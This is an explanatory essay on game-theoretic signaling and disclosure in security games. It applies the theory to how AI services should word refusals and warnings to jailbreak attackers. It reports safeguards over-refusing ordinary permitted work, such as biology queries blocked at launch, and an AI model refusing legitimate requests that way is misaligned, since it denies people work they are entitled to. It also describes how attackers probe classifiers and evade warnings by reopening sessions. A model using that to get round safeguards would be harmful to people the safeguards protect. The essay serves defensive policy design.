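# Signaling and strategic information disclosure in security games, and what AI safeguards should tell attackers

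## What a defender can reveal, and the terms used to analyze it

When an AI service blocks a request, the company that runs it has to choose what to tell the sender. The service can return nothing useful and give no reason, say that it refused, explain the refusal by naming the policy area involved, or report which of its checks flagged the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes one approach in current use, in which a blocked request is marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a sentence of explanation. This response tells a biology teacher that a filter wrongly flagged a lesson plan, but it also tells someone seeking help with a weapon that the request was detected, which may lead them to give up or suggest what to change.

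Game theorists studied choices like this long before chatbots existed, mostly for airport and aircraft security. The defender doesn't have enough protection for every target and knows where it is, but the attacker doesn't. A *signal* is anything the defender lets the attacker observe that may change the attacker's beliefs about protection. A well-chosen signal can deter an attack that the protection itself would not have stopped, while a careless one can reveal where protection is missing.

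### Security games and commitment

A *security game* has a defender, an attacker and a list of targets. The defender has fewer guards or patrols than targets, and the attacker picks one target to hit. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) assigns four payoffs to each target $t$. The defender gets $U_d^c(t)$ if the target is protected when attacked and $U_d^u(t)$ if it is not, and the attacker gets $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$ in the same two cases. Protection must help the defender and hurt the attacker, so $U_d^c > U_d^u$ and $U_a^u > U_a^c$. One side's loss need not equal the other's gain. For example, a failed attack may put the attacker in prison for years and bring the defender very little. Whether talking to an attacker can help the defender depends on this mismatch between losses and gains.

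The defender randomizes because a fixed plan would show the attacker where to go. A target's *coverage* is the probability that it is protected. If the defender flips a fair coin each day to decide whether to guard targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, the three targets have coverage of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking a target with coverage $c$ is $cU_a^c + (1-c)U_a^u$, and the attacker chooses the target where this is highest.

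Most of the field assumes that the attacker has watched long enough to know the coverage. This makes the interaction a *Stackelberg game*, in which the leader (here the defender) commits to a strategy and the follower (the attacker) observes it and responds. Commitment can help the leader considerably, as a small example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

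| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader does better with row a than with row b whichever column the follower picks. So if the two move at the same time, the leader plays a, the follower's best response is c, and each gets 1. If the leader can publicly commit to playing each row half the time, the follower is indifferent between the columns, and the leader gets 2.5 on average if the follower picks d.

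The standard solution concept, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes exactly that. The leader makes the best commitment available given how the follower will respond, the follower responds optimally to any commitment, and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. The usual defense of this optimistic tie-breaking assumption is that the leader can get almost the same result without it. If the leader plays b 51 percent of the time, d becomes strictly better for the follower and the leader still gets 2.49. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) restates the theorem behind this defense, which von Stengel and Zamir proved. For most choices of payoffs, the leader can get as close as desired to the optimistic value however the follower breaks ties. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) questions whether the defender can always induce the favorable response in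 security games, where ties are very common. This matters for disclosure because the most effective warnings tend to leave the attacker exactly indifferent.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program based on these models, ARMOR, to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used another, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. Korzhyk and colleagues nonetheless doubt that attackers always observe the defender's strategy, since surveillance takes effort and undercover officers are hard to count. Their main result is that if any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover just part of it, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also an equilibrium strategy in the game where nobody observes anything. The defender then need not know whether the attacker was watching. The result fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once.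 An AI service is probably closer to that case, because one user can send thousands of requests.

### What a signal does to an attacker's beliefs

Coverage is an average over many days. On any one day the defender also knows the actual deployment, but the standard model doesn't use that knowledge. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) began the study of defenders who reveal some of it on purpose. Earlier work was mostly about how to hide such information. In the paper's example, an attacker has boarded a flight, and the captain may or may not announce that an air marshal is on board.

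What the attacker should conclude from an announcement follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose marshals ride on 40 percent of flights. The captain always announces a marshal who is there, and also announces one on half of the flights that have none. Out of 100 flights, 40 get a true announcement and 30 a false one, so

$$P(\text{marshal}\mid\text{announcement}) = \frac{1 \times 0.4}{1 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.57.$$

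This revised probability is the attacker's *posterior*. On the 30 silent flights, the posterior is zero. The average posterior, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4, the attacker's original probability. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this equality is the only limit Bayes' rule puts on how a sender can change a rational listener's beliefs.

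Suppose an attacker would gain as much from striking an unguarded flight as they would lose by meeting a marshal. They would attack if they put the chance of a marshal at 40 percent, but not at 57 percent, so the announcement protects 70 flights with 40 marshals but exposes the other 30. The captain could bluff somewhat more often before the warning stopped working, and the best scheme bluffs as often as it can while still deterring the attacker. If the captain announced a marshal on every flight, the attacker's belief would stay at 40 percent and the attack would go ahead. The warning works only if the attacker knows the captain's rule and believes that the captain follows it.

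### Who is bound to what

Economists have three main models of strategic communication, and they differ in what ties the sender's hands.

In *Bayesian persuasion*, a model introduced by Kamenica and Gentzkow, the sender commits to a *signaling scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each true state. The sender chooses the scheme before learning the state, the receiver knows the scheme, and the sender must report whatever signal comes up. In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. By choosing how to investigate and then honestly reporting the result, the prosecutor gets convictions in 60 percent of cases, even though the judge knows how the investigation was designed. Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that the commitment assumption is strong, but they list settings where it roughly holds: courts require prosecutors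 to disclose evidence that favors the accused, schools fix their grading policies in advance, and researchers must register drug trials before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a sender gains at least as much under this model as in any other communication game, so its results are an upper bound for a defender whose promises are less credible.

In a *signaling game*, the sender makes no promise in advance. It learns its private type, such as "real server" or "trap", and then chooses the message that gives that type the highest payoff. In equilibrium, sender and receiver each do the best they can given what the other does, and the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) sets out this condition and covers a model by Carroll and Grosu of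 honeypots, decoy computers that waste an intruder's time. The defender can disguise a honeypot as a real system, or a real system as a honeypot. Since this defender never wants the intruder to know which is which, no equilibrium fully reveals the type, though some partly reveal it. When later researchers added a payoff penalty for disguise, fully revealing equilibria appeared, because the penalty lets a message convey information that it otherwise could not.

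*Cheap talk* is a signaling game in which messages are free, nobody can check them and no commitment binds the sender. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth falls. In a zero-sum game, where the two sides want exactly opposite things, every equilibrium gives each player the same payoff as "babbling", in which messages carry no information, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. Sayin and Başar (2019), in *Persuasion-based Robust Sensor Design Against Attackers with Unknown Control Objectives*, explain that a better-informed attacker would do no less damage, so the defender shares nothing useful and the attacker ignores whatever the defender sends.

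Xu and colleagues found that persuasion gains the defender nothing in a zero-sum security game, even if the defender can commit to a signaling scheme. It helps when some outcomes are bad for both sides, such as a failed attack that ruins the attacker but that the defender would still much rather have avoided.

An AI company's refusal message does not fit neatly into any of the three. The software applies the same rule to every request, which is a kind of commitment, and public documentation describes part of that rule. But users cannot inspect the software, and Anthropic warned in a July 2026 description of the cyber safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model that its classifiers might change over time. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) argues that assuming a sender can commit credibly is unreasonable in many settings. A company writing a disclosure policy can most safely treat the persuasion results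 as an upper limit on what it could achieve.

### The AI service as a defender

The attacker in this setting wants a *jailbreak*, an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. A *safety classifier*, a separate and usually smaller model, can check the request before the main model answers. The main model is also trained to refuse requests for such help. A classifier can then check the output, sometimes while it is still streaming to the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that check both requests and outputs, and a *fallback* in which a less capable model takes over the request when a classifier fires.

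The last layer acts on the account after the conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside trained refusals and classifiers, and describes stricter refusals for accounts the company rates as higher risk. According to OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5, an organization whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organization loses access to the model.

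In security game terms, the targets are the harmful tasks an attacker might want done, and coverage is the chance that some layer stops a request for one of them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a rough measure of coverage for one layer only. Unlike an airport with too few guards, a company can have a classifier look at every request. Its coverage is limited instead by how many *false positives*, or legitimate requests blocked by a safeguard, it can tolerate. In its July description, Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, and widening this margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

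The company knows where that boundary runs and which layer stopped a given request. An attacker has to infer both, often by *probing*, which means sending repeated requests to learn how a safeguard behaves. Information reaches the attacker through three channels:

- **Refusal text.** This is the wording a blocked user reads, such as Anthropic's one-sentence explanation.
- **Error behavior.** Error codes, delays and changes of model all carry information, whether or not anyone designed them to. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, and if the request fails them, no text appears. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives a specific error code, `cyber_policy`, for requests that its cyber safeguards stop.
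- **Published descriptions.** Anthropic's July post sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited to benign, lists example uses in each, and explains how far its classifiers are meant to block or allow them.

Attackers share all three channels with legitimate users whom a safeguard has wrongly blocked, and there can be many such users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate people with ordinary questions. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Wrongly blocked users need to know that a safeguard stopped them, roughly why, and where to complain. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells them that a safety notice does not by itself mean they broke the rules. It suggests retrying an allowed request with a narrower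 scope and explains how to report a mistaken block.

The basic security game leaves out these users. Its only receiver is the attacker, so a vaguer message hurts the defender only by weakening deterrence. Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss senders with more than one receiver, but an AI company faces a harder problem because it often cannot tell which kind of reader it is addressing. It blocked the teacher because it could not reliably tell the teacher from an attacker.

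## Calculating when a warning deters an attack

Xu and colleagues calculated exactly how often the captain should bluff and devised a test of whether warnings are worth sending at all. Both calculations require only a target's coverage and its four payoffs.

### The two-stage model

In the first stage, the defender commits to a random allocation of protection and to a signaling scheme for each target. The attacker knows both and picks a target to approach, for instance by boarding a flight. In the second stage, the defender, who knows whether that target is protected today, sends a signal according to the scheme, and the attacker either attacks or leaves. If the attacker leaves, both sides get a payoff of zero. The attacker's payoff is negative for attacking a protected target and positive for attacking an unprotected one, so $U_a^c < 0 < U_a^u$.

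Two signals are enough for each target because the attacker has only two options. One signal, a warning, makes the attacker leave, and the other, which could be silence, makes the attacker go ahead. Suppose a captain had three possible announcements, and two of them made the attacker leave. The captain could replace those two with a single announcement, and the attacker would still leave, because leaving was the better choice after either one. A five-step scale of threatening messages therefore deters no better than a single well-calibrated warning. Two signals are still enough if the attacker has private information. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) points out that some optimal scheme uses no more signals than there are possible states, and here the only states are "protected" and "unprotected".

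Write $z$ for the target's coverage. A signaling scheme for that target then comes down to two numbers:

- $p$ is the probability that the target has protection and the attacker gets a warning.
- $q$ is the probability that the target has no protection and the attacker gets a warning anyway.

Silence accounts for the rest, with probability $z-p$ on a protected target and $1-z-q$ on an unprotected one. The best scheme solves a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums:

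$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{p,\,q}\quad & (z-p)\,U_d^c + (1-z-q)\,U_d^u \\
\text{subject to}\quad & p\,U_a^c + q\,U_a^u \le 0, \\
& (z-p)\,U_a^c + (1-z-q)\,U_a^u \ge 0, \\
& 0 \le p \le z, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1-z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is the defender's expected payoff. It counts only cases without a warning, because a warned attacker leaves and both sides get zero. The first constraint requires that a warned attacker would not gain, on average, by attacking. The second requires that an unwarned attacker would not lose, on average, by attacking. The last line limits the warnings given in protected and unprotected cases to the number of cases of each kind.

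If the attacker would attack without any signal, and warnings are worth sending, the solution is short. The defender warns in every protected case, so $p = z$, and then adds false warnings until the first constraint holds with equality:

$$
q = z \cdot \frac{-U_a^c}{U_a^u}.
$$

The defender can thus send up to $-U_a^c/U_a^u$ false warnings for each true one. This limit depends only on the attacker's payoffs. If the attacker loses three times as much when caught as it gains from a success, the limit is three.

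### Nine marshals and twenty flights

Xu and colleagues illustrate the method with $n-1$ marshals and $2n$ equally valuable flights. When $n = 10$, 9 marshals are spread over 20 flights, so each flight has a 0.45 probability of being guarded. A strike on an unguarded flight gives the attacker 1 and the defender −2, while a strike on a guarded flight gives the attacker −1 and the defender 1.

Without signals, the attacker expects 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.1 from attacking. This is better than the 0 from not attacking, so the attacker attacks, and the defender expects 0.55 × (−2) + 0.45 × 1 = −0.65. A tenth marshal would raise coverage to 0.5 and reduce the attacker's expected payoff to 0, which would prevent the attack under the usual assumption that an indifferent attacker doesn't attack.

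With signals, the ratio of false to true warnings is 1. The captains of all 9 guarded flights announce a marshal, and on average the captains of 9 of the 11 unguarded flights do too. An attacker who hears an announcement has an even chance of facing a marshal, and leaves. Attacks happen only on the two silent flights, and the attacker is on one of them with probability 0.1. The defender's expected payoff is therefore 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, and the attacker's is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as before.

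The advantage grows with the size of the airline. With 99 marshals and 200 flights, the defender's expected payoff is −0.515 without announcements and −0.02 with them.

Xu and colleagues prove that the best scheme never changes the attacker's expected payoff. After a warning, an attacker expects a payoff of zero whether he attacks or leaves, so leaving doesn't change his overall payoff. Announcements stop attacks that are already under way, but they don't make boarding a plane with bad intentions any less attractive. To reduce the number of people who try, the defender has to raise coverage or increase the penalty for getting caught.

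Kamenica and Gentzkow found the same pattern in persuasion problems generally. A receiver who takes the action the sender least wants is certain about the state, just as an attacker on a silent flight knows there is no marshal. If captains sometimes stayed silent about a real marshal, they could announce that marshal too, and the extra true announcement would let them make another false one that still deterred attackers.

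### When signaling helps

Let $U_{att} = zU_a^c + (1-z)U_a^u$ be what the attacker expects from attacking when there are no signals. Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues states that the best signaling scheme gives the defender strictly more than no signaling if and only if

$$
U_{att}\,\bigl(U_d^c\,U_a^u - U_a^c\,U_d^u\bigr) < 0.
$$

The expression in brackets compares what a warning costs the defender with what it saves. Take an attacker who is willing to attack, so that $U_{att} > 0$. When the defender warns this attacker away from a protected target, the defender gives up $U_d^c$, the benefit of a catch. In exchange, the defender can send $-U_a^c/U_a^u$ false warnings, each of which avoids a loss of $-U_d^u$. The exchange pays if

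$$
(-U_d^u)\cdot\frac{-U_a^c}{U_a^u} > U_d^c,
$$

which is the same as saying that the bracket is negative. In the flight example, each true warning saves 2 and costs 1. Multiplying this gain of 1 by the coverage of 0.45 gives 0.45, the difference between −0.65 and −0.2.

The condition tends to hold when a successful attack hurts the defender more than it helps the attacker, or when capture hurts the attacker more than it helps the defender. Terrorism against aircraft plausibly has both features. A zero-sum game can have neither, because $U_d^c = -U_a^c$ and $U_d^u = -U_a^u$. The bracket then equals zero, and the defender's loss from true warnings cancels the gain from false ones.

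The inequality can also hold when $U_{att}$ is negative and the bracket is positive. In that case the attacker would stay away without a signal, and the defender gains by enticing an attack. Suppose the defender gets 2 from a catch and −1 from a miss, the attacker gets −1 and 1, and coverage is 0.6. With no signals the attacker expects −0.2 and doesn't attack, so both sides get zero. Now suppose the defender reveals the protection one third of the time when it is present, and otherwise stays silent. After silence, protection is equally likely to be present or absent, so the attacker expects zero from attacking. If an indifferent attacker goes ahead, the defender expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 overall. Xu and colleagues mention honeypots as a natural example, since a defender loses little if someone breaks into a decoy. When a missed attack would do serious harm, the defender does better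 to deter it.

This example also shows that extra coverage can hurt the defender when there are no signals. At coverage of 0.4, the attacker would attack and the defender would expect a payoff of 0.2. Raising coverage to 0.6 lowers the defender's expected payoff because it deters that attack. Xu and colleagues prove that extra coverage never makes the defender worse off when signals are optimal. They use this result to find the best allocation and the best signals together, with about as much computation as the ordinary security game needs. In their simulations of more than 20,000 random games, signaling helped most where the defender would otherwise have had a negative payoff.

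### An invented case: reviewing AI accounts

The same calculation can apply to an AI developer's safeguards, though it suits some better than others. A warning adds little when a classifier blocks a request, because the attacker sees the result at once. Intensive review of an account is more like the air marshal, because the attacker can't see whether it is happening.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can intensively review up to 30 percent of sessions. If an attacker completes a harmful task without review, the attacker gets 2 and the developer gets −10. If review catches the attacker, the attacker gets −3, perhaps through a ban and a report to the police, and the developer gets 1. Before the task is complete, the developer can display a warning that the session may be under review.

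Without warnings, the attacker's expected payoff is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 2 = 0.5, so the attack goes ahead. The developer's expected payoff is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−10) = −6.7. The test in Theorem 1 gives 0.5 × (1 × 2 − 3 × 10) = −14, which is negative, so warnings help. They deter the attacker as long as there are at most 3/2 = 1.5 false warnings for each true one. Out of 100 attack sessions, the developer should warn in all 30 that are under review and 45 of the 70 that are not.

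A warned attacker puts the chance of review at 30/75 = 40 percent and expects a payoff of 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0 from continuing, so leaving is just as good. The other 25 sessions get no warning and no review. Averaged over all 100 sessions, the developer loses 2.5 and the attacker gains 0.5. The table compares this scheme with some alternatives.

| Policy, per 100 attack sessions | Reviewed sessions warned | Other sessions warned | Chance of review after a warning | Developer's expected payoff | Attacker's expected payoff |
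|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 0 | 0 | – | −6.7 | 0.5 |
| Warn only reviewed sessions | 30 | 0 | 100% | −7.0 | 1.4 |
| Best scheme | 30 | 45 | 40% | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Best scheme with a margin | 30 | 40 | 43% | −3.0 | 0.6 |
| Warn every session | 30 | 70 | 30% | −6.7 | 0.5 |

The worst policy for the developer is the perfectly informative one. It deters the 30 attackers whom the review would have caught, and the other 70 learn that they are safe. Showing a warning on every session has no effect, just as announcing a marshal on every flight has none. A cautious developer would probably prefer the version with a margin, which gives up 0.5 but doesn't depend on how an indifferent attacker breaks a tie.

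Kamenica and Gentzkow's graphical method gives the same answer. The graph shows the developer's expected payoff at each level of the attacker's belief that review is under way. The payoff is −10 at a belief of zero, rises to −5.6 just below 40 percent, and jumps to 0 at 40 percent, where the attacker gives up. A signaling scheme mixes points on this graph whose beliefs average 30 percent. The best mixture lies on the straight line from the graph's starting point to the top of the jump, which gives an expected payoff of −2.5 at 30 percent.

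One more percentage point of review reduces the developer's loss by 0.11 without warnings and by 0.25 with them, so a developer who adopts warnings has more reason to pay for reviewers. At 40 percent coverage, the attacker stays away even without warnings.

The developer can get the same probabilities without false warnings by choosing which sessions to warn before choosing which to review. It could warn a random 75 percent of sessions that they may be reviewed, then review 40 percent of those and none of the rest, so every warning would be true. In the model, a signal's wording affects attackers only by changing how likely they think a review is.

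### Warnings that legitimate users also see

Hospitals face a version of this problem when employees look up the records of neighbors, relatives or celebrities. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models a system that grants such requests, sometimes warns that the access may be investigated, and audits some cases at the end of the day. Because the audit comes after the warning, the auditor has no secret knowledge when the warning appears, and instead commits to how often it will later audit each kind of case.

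Their version of the linear program adds a penalty for every legitimate employee whom a warning scares away. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which already used an unoptimized warning screen, 18.6 percent of users backed out when they saw it. The researchers tested their scheme on logs of about 10.75 million record accesses over 56 working days, with roughly 460 suspicious accesses a day and enough staff to audit 30 to 70 of them. The scheme improved the auditor's expected payoff by 3 to 77 percent over the same auditing model without warnings. The gain was largest when the audit budget was large and the penalty for each employee scared away was small.

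These results use real traffic but simulated attackers. A domain expert helped set the payoffs, and the model assumes a perfectly rational attacker, so the percentages measure what warnings would achieve if those assumptions held. They don't show that a warning deterred any actual employee from snooping.

Yan and colleagues prove that the best scheme sends no warnings once the expected loss from scaring legitimate users exceeds the loss from a missed attack. They also find that the auditor should warn only about the type of access that attackers find most attractive, because other warnings annoy people without deterring attackers.

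In the invented AI case, suppose that only 1 session in 100 is an attack, that the developer shows warnings to legitimate users at the same 75 percent rate, and that warned users quit as often as the hospital's staff did. About 14 legitimate users would then leave for every attack session (99 × 0.75 × 0.186 ≈ 13.8). The warnings reduce the developer's losses by 4.2 per attack session, so they are worthwhile only if losing a legitimate user does less than about 0.3 of harm to the developer, or 3 percent of the damage from a missed attack. That might be true for help with a biological weapon, but it is much less plausible for routine spam.

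A developer can ease this tradeoff by choosing more carefully whom to review. Liu and Shen (2026), in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, study a defender who sends no signals but runs a cheap, error-prone check first and directs full audits to the cases where the check finds a clue. In their experiments, even a small budget for the first check significantly improved the defender's payoff. A classifier that picks accounts for human reviewers could serve as this first check. Coverage in the model is the chance that an attacker's session gets reviewed, which can be far above the average for all sessions.

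### Attackers of several kinds

The best scheme in the AI example depends on knowing that success is worth 2 to the attacker. If it is worth 3 to some attackers, they will ignore a warning that carries a 40 percent chance of review, and the developer will lose 6.7 on average to each of them, the same as with no warnings. To deter them, the developer must cut the false warnings from 45 to 30, which raises the chance of review after a warning to 50 percent. The developer then loses 4.0 on average to either kind of attacker. This second scheme is better if success is worth 3 to more than about 36 percent of attackers.

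A developer who could recognize each kind might do better by sending them different warnings. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studies this for a leader who faces followers with different private payoffs, or "types". In its main example, a large firm wants to keep a start-up out of its market but doesn't know which of two products the start-up will make. The firm succeeds 55 percent of the time if it can only commit to a strategy, and more than 85 percent of the time if it later learns the start-up's type and can tailor its signals.

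If the leader can't observe the type, it can ask, but then it has to design the signals so that nobody gains by lying. In the example, this restriction lowers the success rate to somewhat under 80 percent. It would matter for AI services too, because attackers would have a reason to pose as security researchers if verified researchers received more informative refusals than other users.

When the list of possible actions is modest, a single linear program quickly computes the best policy with signals. Finding the best commitment without signals is NP-hard even then, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Security games are harder because the number of ways to distribute guards grows very fast as the game gets larger. Xu, Freeman and colleagues show that computing the best policy with signals in these games is NP-hard even if each type of attacker cares about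 at most four targets. They find a fast method for the case where each type either attacks one particular target or gives up, as when a passenger decides whether to dodge the fare at the nearest station. Many jailbreak attempts may fit this case, with one person wanting one forbidden thing, but the method assumes that attackers can't pass themselves off as another type.

They also observe that a leader who must send the same signal to every type gains nothing in their model. A shared signal still helps the defender in the marshal example, where everyone on board hears the same captain, because the timing is different. Their follower makes the entire choice after hearing the signal, so the leader could commit directly to the strategy its best signal would have suggested. The attacker on the plane has already picked a flight and hears only one captain. An attacker who could hear all 20 captains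 would board one of the two silent flights, and the defender would get −2, far worse than with no announcements. In 2015, Xu and colleagues left open the case of an attacker who watches several targets, which is probably the normal case for a service on which one person can open many sessions.

### A checklist of assumptions

Four assumptions behind these calculations are worth checking before basing a real disclosure policy on them. Three are doubtful for jailbreaks, and the other depends on the penalty.

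- **The attacker knows the scheme and believes the defender follows it.** This is doubtful. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) points out that a receiver who doesn't know the scheme can't apply Bayes' rule to the signal at all. The developer in the example would have to publish the fact that 60 percent of its warnings lead to no review, and then resist an obvious temptation. Once it knows which sessions are under review, it would rather stay silent in those and catch the attacker, and warn in all the others. Xu, Freeman and colleagues expect repeated play to solve this, since followers learn how signals relate to actions and the leader wants to protect its reputation. But an attacker who quits after a warning may never find out whether anyone was watching, which makes a developer's reputation for review slow to build. Real attackers may also misjudge probabilities they have been told.

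- **A warned attacker can walk away, and walking away ends the attempt.** The first half is plausible if the warning comes early enough and the developer doesn't punish people who stop. The second half is doubtful. In the example, an attacker who abandons every warned session and opens a new one will reach an unwarned session after four tries on average. Since the developer never reviews those, each such attacker costs it 10, compared with 6.7 if it had never sent a warning. Yan and colleagues argue that this tactic fails in a hospital, because an employee who quits has revealed who they are, and the auditor can set aside 1 to 5 percent of the budget to investigate repeated attempts. That works for staff with names and salaries. An AI developer would need some way to connect a new account to the one that received the warning.

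- **The attacker has no cheap way to test the signal.** This is doubtful wherever safeguards respond immediately, and more reasonable for review that happens out of sight. Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, show that a receiver's ability to buy more information hurts the sender even if the receiver never uses it, because the sender has to choose signals that leave no reason to check. Suppose a warned attacker could pay 0.8 to learn for certain whether a session was under review. The developer could then afford only 20 false warnings instead of 45, and its expected loss would double to 5.0. Attackers may also learn from each other. Vurankaya and Topcu design a method by which a sender can gradually adapt to a receiver's hidden source of information by watching what the receiver does, but it requires the source to stay the same throughout.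 Ignoring small test attacks can be expensive: in an example from Nagórko, Ciosmak and Michalak (2023), in *Two-phase Attacks in Security Games*, they cut an unprepared defender's expected payoff from 0.7 to −175.

- **The two sides' interests are not wholly opposed.** This holds if capture costs the attacker something substantial that is worth much less to the developer. Prosecution, or the loss of an account that a business depends on, would qualify. The loss of a free account that takes minutes to replace might not. If the penalty in the example fell from 3 to 1, the best scheme would reduce the developer's loss only from 6.7 to 5.5. At a penalty of 0.2, warnings would gain the developer nothing, however well it worded them.

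## Choosing between announcing protection and keeping it secret

The captain's warning comes after an attacker has boarded, but a defender has to decide well before then what to tell the public about its protection in general. It can reveal where the protection is, only how much there is, or nothing. Traffic police make this choice regularly, and the simplest model of it is about speeding.

### Ten roads and a few officers

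Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked when police should tell drivers where officers are posted. Suppose there are $Z$ roads and $G$ officers, and an officer catches everyone who speeds on the road they watch. Speeding is worth $V$ to a driver, and the fine is $K$. If the posts are random and secret, a speeding driver pays the fine with probability $G/Z$. Drivers therefore obey the limit everywhere if $KG/Z > V$, and nowhere if $KG/Z < V$. If the police announce the posts, drivers obey on those $G$ roads as long as $K > V$, and speed on all the others. Announcing is therefore better when

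$$
\frac{KG}{Z} < V < K.
$$

Suppose there are ten roads, and a driver gains 1 from speeding but pays a fine of 4 if an officer is posted on that road. With two officers at secret posts, the expected fine is 4 × 2/10 = 0.8, which is less than the gain, so everyone speeds. Announcing the posts would stop speeding on those two roads. With three officers, the expected fine rises to 1.2, so secrecy stops speeding on all ten roads, while announcing the posts would stop it on only three.

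Two officers can protect far more than two roads if the police don't announce exactly where they are. Suppose the police name eight roads and say that two officers are somewhere on them. The expected fine on a named road is 4 × 2/8 = 1, which just cancels the gain from speeding. Naming seven roads would make the expected fine exceed the gain. This is the same two-signal scheme as in the flight example. A speeder nets −3 if caught and 1 if not, so each true warning allows three false ones, and two officers allow eight warnings in total. Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), the working paper behind the article, covers partial announcements like this and mentions that the California Highway Patrol announced checks for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80 in 2004.

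Hiding the officers' locations works only if drivers know roughly how many officers there are. If drivers believed there were two officers when there were three, they would expect a fine of 0.8 and would speed. A defender with plenty of protection should therefore publicize the total amount of protection and the penalty, but hide the locations.

Real offenders differ in how much they gain from breaking a rule. Lazear's main application is exams, where a student decides which topics to learn, and learning a topic is like obeying the limit on a road. In one example, an exam has 10 questions drawn from 100 topics. The student loses 0.5 for each unlearned topic that comes up, and the effort of learning a topic varies between 0 and 1. If most topics take an effort close to 1, students learn about 2.5 topics when the teacher announces the questions and almost none when the teacher doesn't. If most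 take an effort close to 0, they learn about 7.5 topics when the questions are announced and almost 10 when they are secret. Secrecy therefore works well on people who gain little from breaking a rule, but determined offenders respond only when punishment is nearly certain.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) proves that police who want to minimize crime never need more than two levels of enforcement, a heavy one for one group and a light one for another, even if people in both groups are equally likely to offend. In the paper's example, half of 100 citizens will commit a crime unless they are certain to be caught, and the police can check 50 people. Random checks prevent none of the 50 crimes. If the police instead announce that they will check all 50 brown-eyed citizens and nobody else, the number of crimes falls to 25. The method works only if people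 cannot change groups, which is why the example uses eye color.

The Belgian police in the study announce the section of highway where they will check speeds and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic they will monitor or the position of the radar. Drivers who knew the exact spot could brake there and speed up again afterwards.

### Hiding which targets are worth attacking

A defender may also know something about the targets themselves. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) adds an outside "security state" to the standard game. This state affects what an attack is worth, and only the defender observes it. The defender commits to rules for allocating guards and making public statements, both of which can depend on the state. The attacker knows the rules, hears the statement and then picks a target.

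Their example is a wildlife sanctuary with two lowland and two mountain pastures. Each day two rhinos go to either the lowlands or the mountains and occupy one pasture each, leaving the other two pastures empty. Say they choose the lowlands on 55 percent of days. The ranger tracks them by radio tag and guards one of the two occupied pastures, picking each half the time. A poacher gets 2 for killing a rhino, −1 for going to the guarded pasture, −0.5 for going to an empty one and 0 for staying home. The ranger gets −10 if a rhino is killed.

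If the ranger says nothing, the poacher's expected payoff from going to a lowland pasture is

$$
0.55 \times (0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1) - 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.05,
$$

so the poacher goes, and the ranger loses 0.55 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.75 a day on average. Now suppose that the ranger makes a daily statement. Out of 100 days, the ranger admits on 10 of the 55 lowland days that the rhinos are in the lowlands. On the other 45 lowland days and all 45 mountain days, the ranger gives the same vague statement. After a vague statement the two terrains are equally likely, the poacher expects 0 from any trip and stays home. The poacher attacks only on the 10 days of candor, and the ranger's average loss falls to 0.5.

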